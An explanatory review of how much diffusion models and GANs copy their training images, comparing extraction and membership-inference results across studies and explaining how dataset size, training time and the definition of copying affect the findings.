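A diffusion model learns by removing noise from training images, so its network works with those images directly, while a GAN's generator never receives them. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of model by generating about a million images from each of seven published models trained on CIFAR-10.

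A fixed pixel distance did not work, because nearly all the matches it found were plain blue skies or green landscapes. They therefore compared the distance from a generated image $\hat x$ to its nearest training image $x$ with its average distance to the 50 nearest:

$$\frac{\|\hat x-x\|}{\tfrac12\,\overline{\|\hat x-y\|}}$$

where the bar is the average over those 50 images $y$. A low value means that $\hat x$ is unusually close to one training image in particular.

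| Model | Type | Training images copied | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

Both diffusion models copied more training images than any of the GANs, and OpenAI-DDPM copied twice as many as StyleGAN-ADA at the same FID. However, FID tends to rate GANs more favourably than human judges do, so models with equal scores may differ in quality. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that better models memorise more. Among the five GANs, the rank correlation between quality and copying is 0.7, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

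The best-known figure in "Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models", 1,280 copied images, pools the output of 16 diffusion models, each trained on a different random half of CIFAR-10, so it is not comparable with the figures in the table. Of the 361 images copied by a StyleGAN trained on half of the data, 244 were also among the 1,280. Chance would produce an overlap of about 10, so some images are easy for both kinds of model to memorise.

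Membership inference gave the same ranking. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 50% of a diffusion model's training images and less than 30% of a GAN's. The attack on GANs used the discriminator, which can reveal far more than the generator, so the difference may be even larger when a GAN's generator is published without its discriminator.

Majhi and Bagchi found a sharper contrast in small models trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. They drew 500 samples from each model and counted those within a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

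| Training images | Copies among 500 diffusion samples |
|---|---|
| 100 | 483 |
| 200 | 401 and 394 (two runs) |
| 500 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 2 and 6 (two runs) |
| 1,000, trained three times longer | 24 |
| 2,000 or more | 0 |

None of their 13 GANs and variational autoencoders produced copies, even though some were trained on only 50 images. BigGAN and StyleGAN2, however, copied heavily, so the type of model alone cannot explain copying. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) similarly attributes memorisation to the combination of data, architecture and optimisation.

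### When diffusion models start to memorise

The perfect solution to a diffusion model's training problem is to memorise. In the standard setting, adding noise for a time $t$ shrinks each training image $x_i$ by a factor $e^{-t}$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta_t = 1-e^{-2t}$. The noisy training set then has the density

$$P_t(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathcal N\big(x;\,e^{-t}x_i,\,\Delta_t I\big)$$

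which is a kernel density estimator whose width shrinks to zero with $t$, so a model that fits it exactly returns only training images.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that training usually stops long before this point. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits and identified memorised samples by the ratio rule, with a threshold of 1/3.

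With a network of 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images, the model could therefore train for roughly 200,000 more steps after reaching good quality before it began to copy. With 8,192 images, it could train for more than two million more. With fewer than about 330 images, it would begin to copy before image quality levelled off.

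Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by the order in which networks learn. The function the network has to fit has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any sample of faces, and a rapidly varying part specific to the training images. Networks learn smooth functions first. If the training set is large enough relative to the network's capacity, the network can never fit the rapidly varying part and does not memorise, however long it trains. The delay remained when every training step used the whole set, so it is not simply a result of each image appearing less often in a larger set.

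Doubling the network's width halved the training time it took both to reach good quality and to start memorising, so after a fixed number of steps a larger network is more likely to have started copying. This may be why Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found that larger diffusion models still memorised at training set sizes where smaller ones had stopped.

Pham also describes an intermediate stage as the training set grows, in which some samples no longer match any training image but still closely match other samples from the same model. These "spurious" images become more common as memorisation declines, then disappear as the model starts to generalise. Counting duplicates among the samples would detect them, even though they are not copies of training images.

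Duplicated training images are an exception to this. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a duplicated subset memorised the duplicates while generalising on the rest. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, the number of images they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986.

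### What carries over to GANs

Experiments directly show the effect of dataset size in both GANs and diffusion models. The images that StyleGAN copies overlap heavily with those that diffusion models copy, which suggests that the same kinds of image are at risk in both.

The timing probably carries over to GANs only in part. The 300 steps per image come from a problem whose target stays fixed, whereas a generator's target moves every time the discriminator changes. Nagarajan and colleagues predict that GANs copy more the longer they train, and that the training needed for copying grows at least in proportion to the number of images, but they tested this only on small artificial problems. An attack on the identities in StyleGAN's training set also became more precise after FID had levelled off.

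FID stays flat as a diffusion model begins to copy, so it doesn't reveal the copying. But when a GAN is trained on little data, FID rises as the discriminator overfits, which leads developers to stop training, perhaps before the GAN has copied much. Bai and colleagues warn that no single stopping point suits all the data, because a GAN may already be memorising cars while it is still learning to draw birds.

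The evidence on model size is weaker for GANs. In the comparison by Bai and colleagues, the more complex GANs had more negative copying scores, but the models also differed in architecture, training method and image quality.

### Why studies of similar GANs disagree

| Study | Training images | Evidence examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 10 to 180,000 | Gap between training and held-out scores | Overfitting only with 10 images |
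| Webster and colleagues (faces) | 26,000 | Gap in recovery errors | None detected |
| Feng and colleagues | 200 to 30,000 | Pixel distance, 1,024 samples | Heavy copying from small sets |
| Nasr and colleagues | 50,000 | Relative pixel distance, a million samples | 49 to 150 images copied |
| Majhi and Bagchi | 50 to 50,000 | Pixel distance, 500 samples | No copies |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in sample size. If one output in a thousand were a copy, a batch of 500 would contain none about 61% of the time, while a million samples would contain about a thousand copies. Finding no copies among 500 samples rules out only rates above about 0.6%. The recovery test would also miss copying on the scale that Nasr and colleagues found, because if a GAN had memorised 0.3% of its training images, as StyleGAN-ADA did, a comparison of 2,000 training images would include only about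 six memorised ones.

The definition of copying matters as much. BigGAN with augmentation had the worst copying score in one study, yet DiffBigGAN, a model of the same kind, reproduced only 57 of 50,000 training images in another. Both results can be correct because the first study measured whether samples were closer to the training set, on average, than new photographs were, while the second counted near-exact copies.

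A third definition measures memorisation of a single training image by how much its log-likelihood rises when it is added to the training set. Van den Burg and Williams (2021) used this definition in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models* and found memorisation early in the training of variational autoencoders that nearest-neighbour tests did not capture. A GAN has no likelihood to compare, so the same test would need a substitute, such as counting how often samples fall near the image with and without it in the training set.

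The choice of distance can reverse a conclusion about copying, even for the same samples. For GANs trained on 1,000 flower images, *When does GAN replicate?* set a cut-off in Inception features that flagged about as many matches as the pixel cut-off. Almost all the pixel matches were genuine copies, but a human rater rejected 60% of the feature matches for BigGAN and 94% for StyleGAN2 because those pairs shared only some features.
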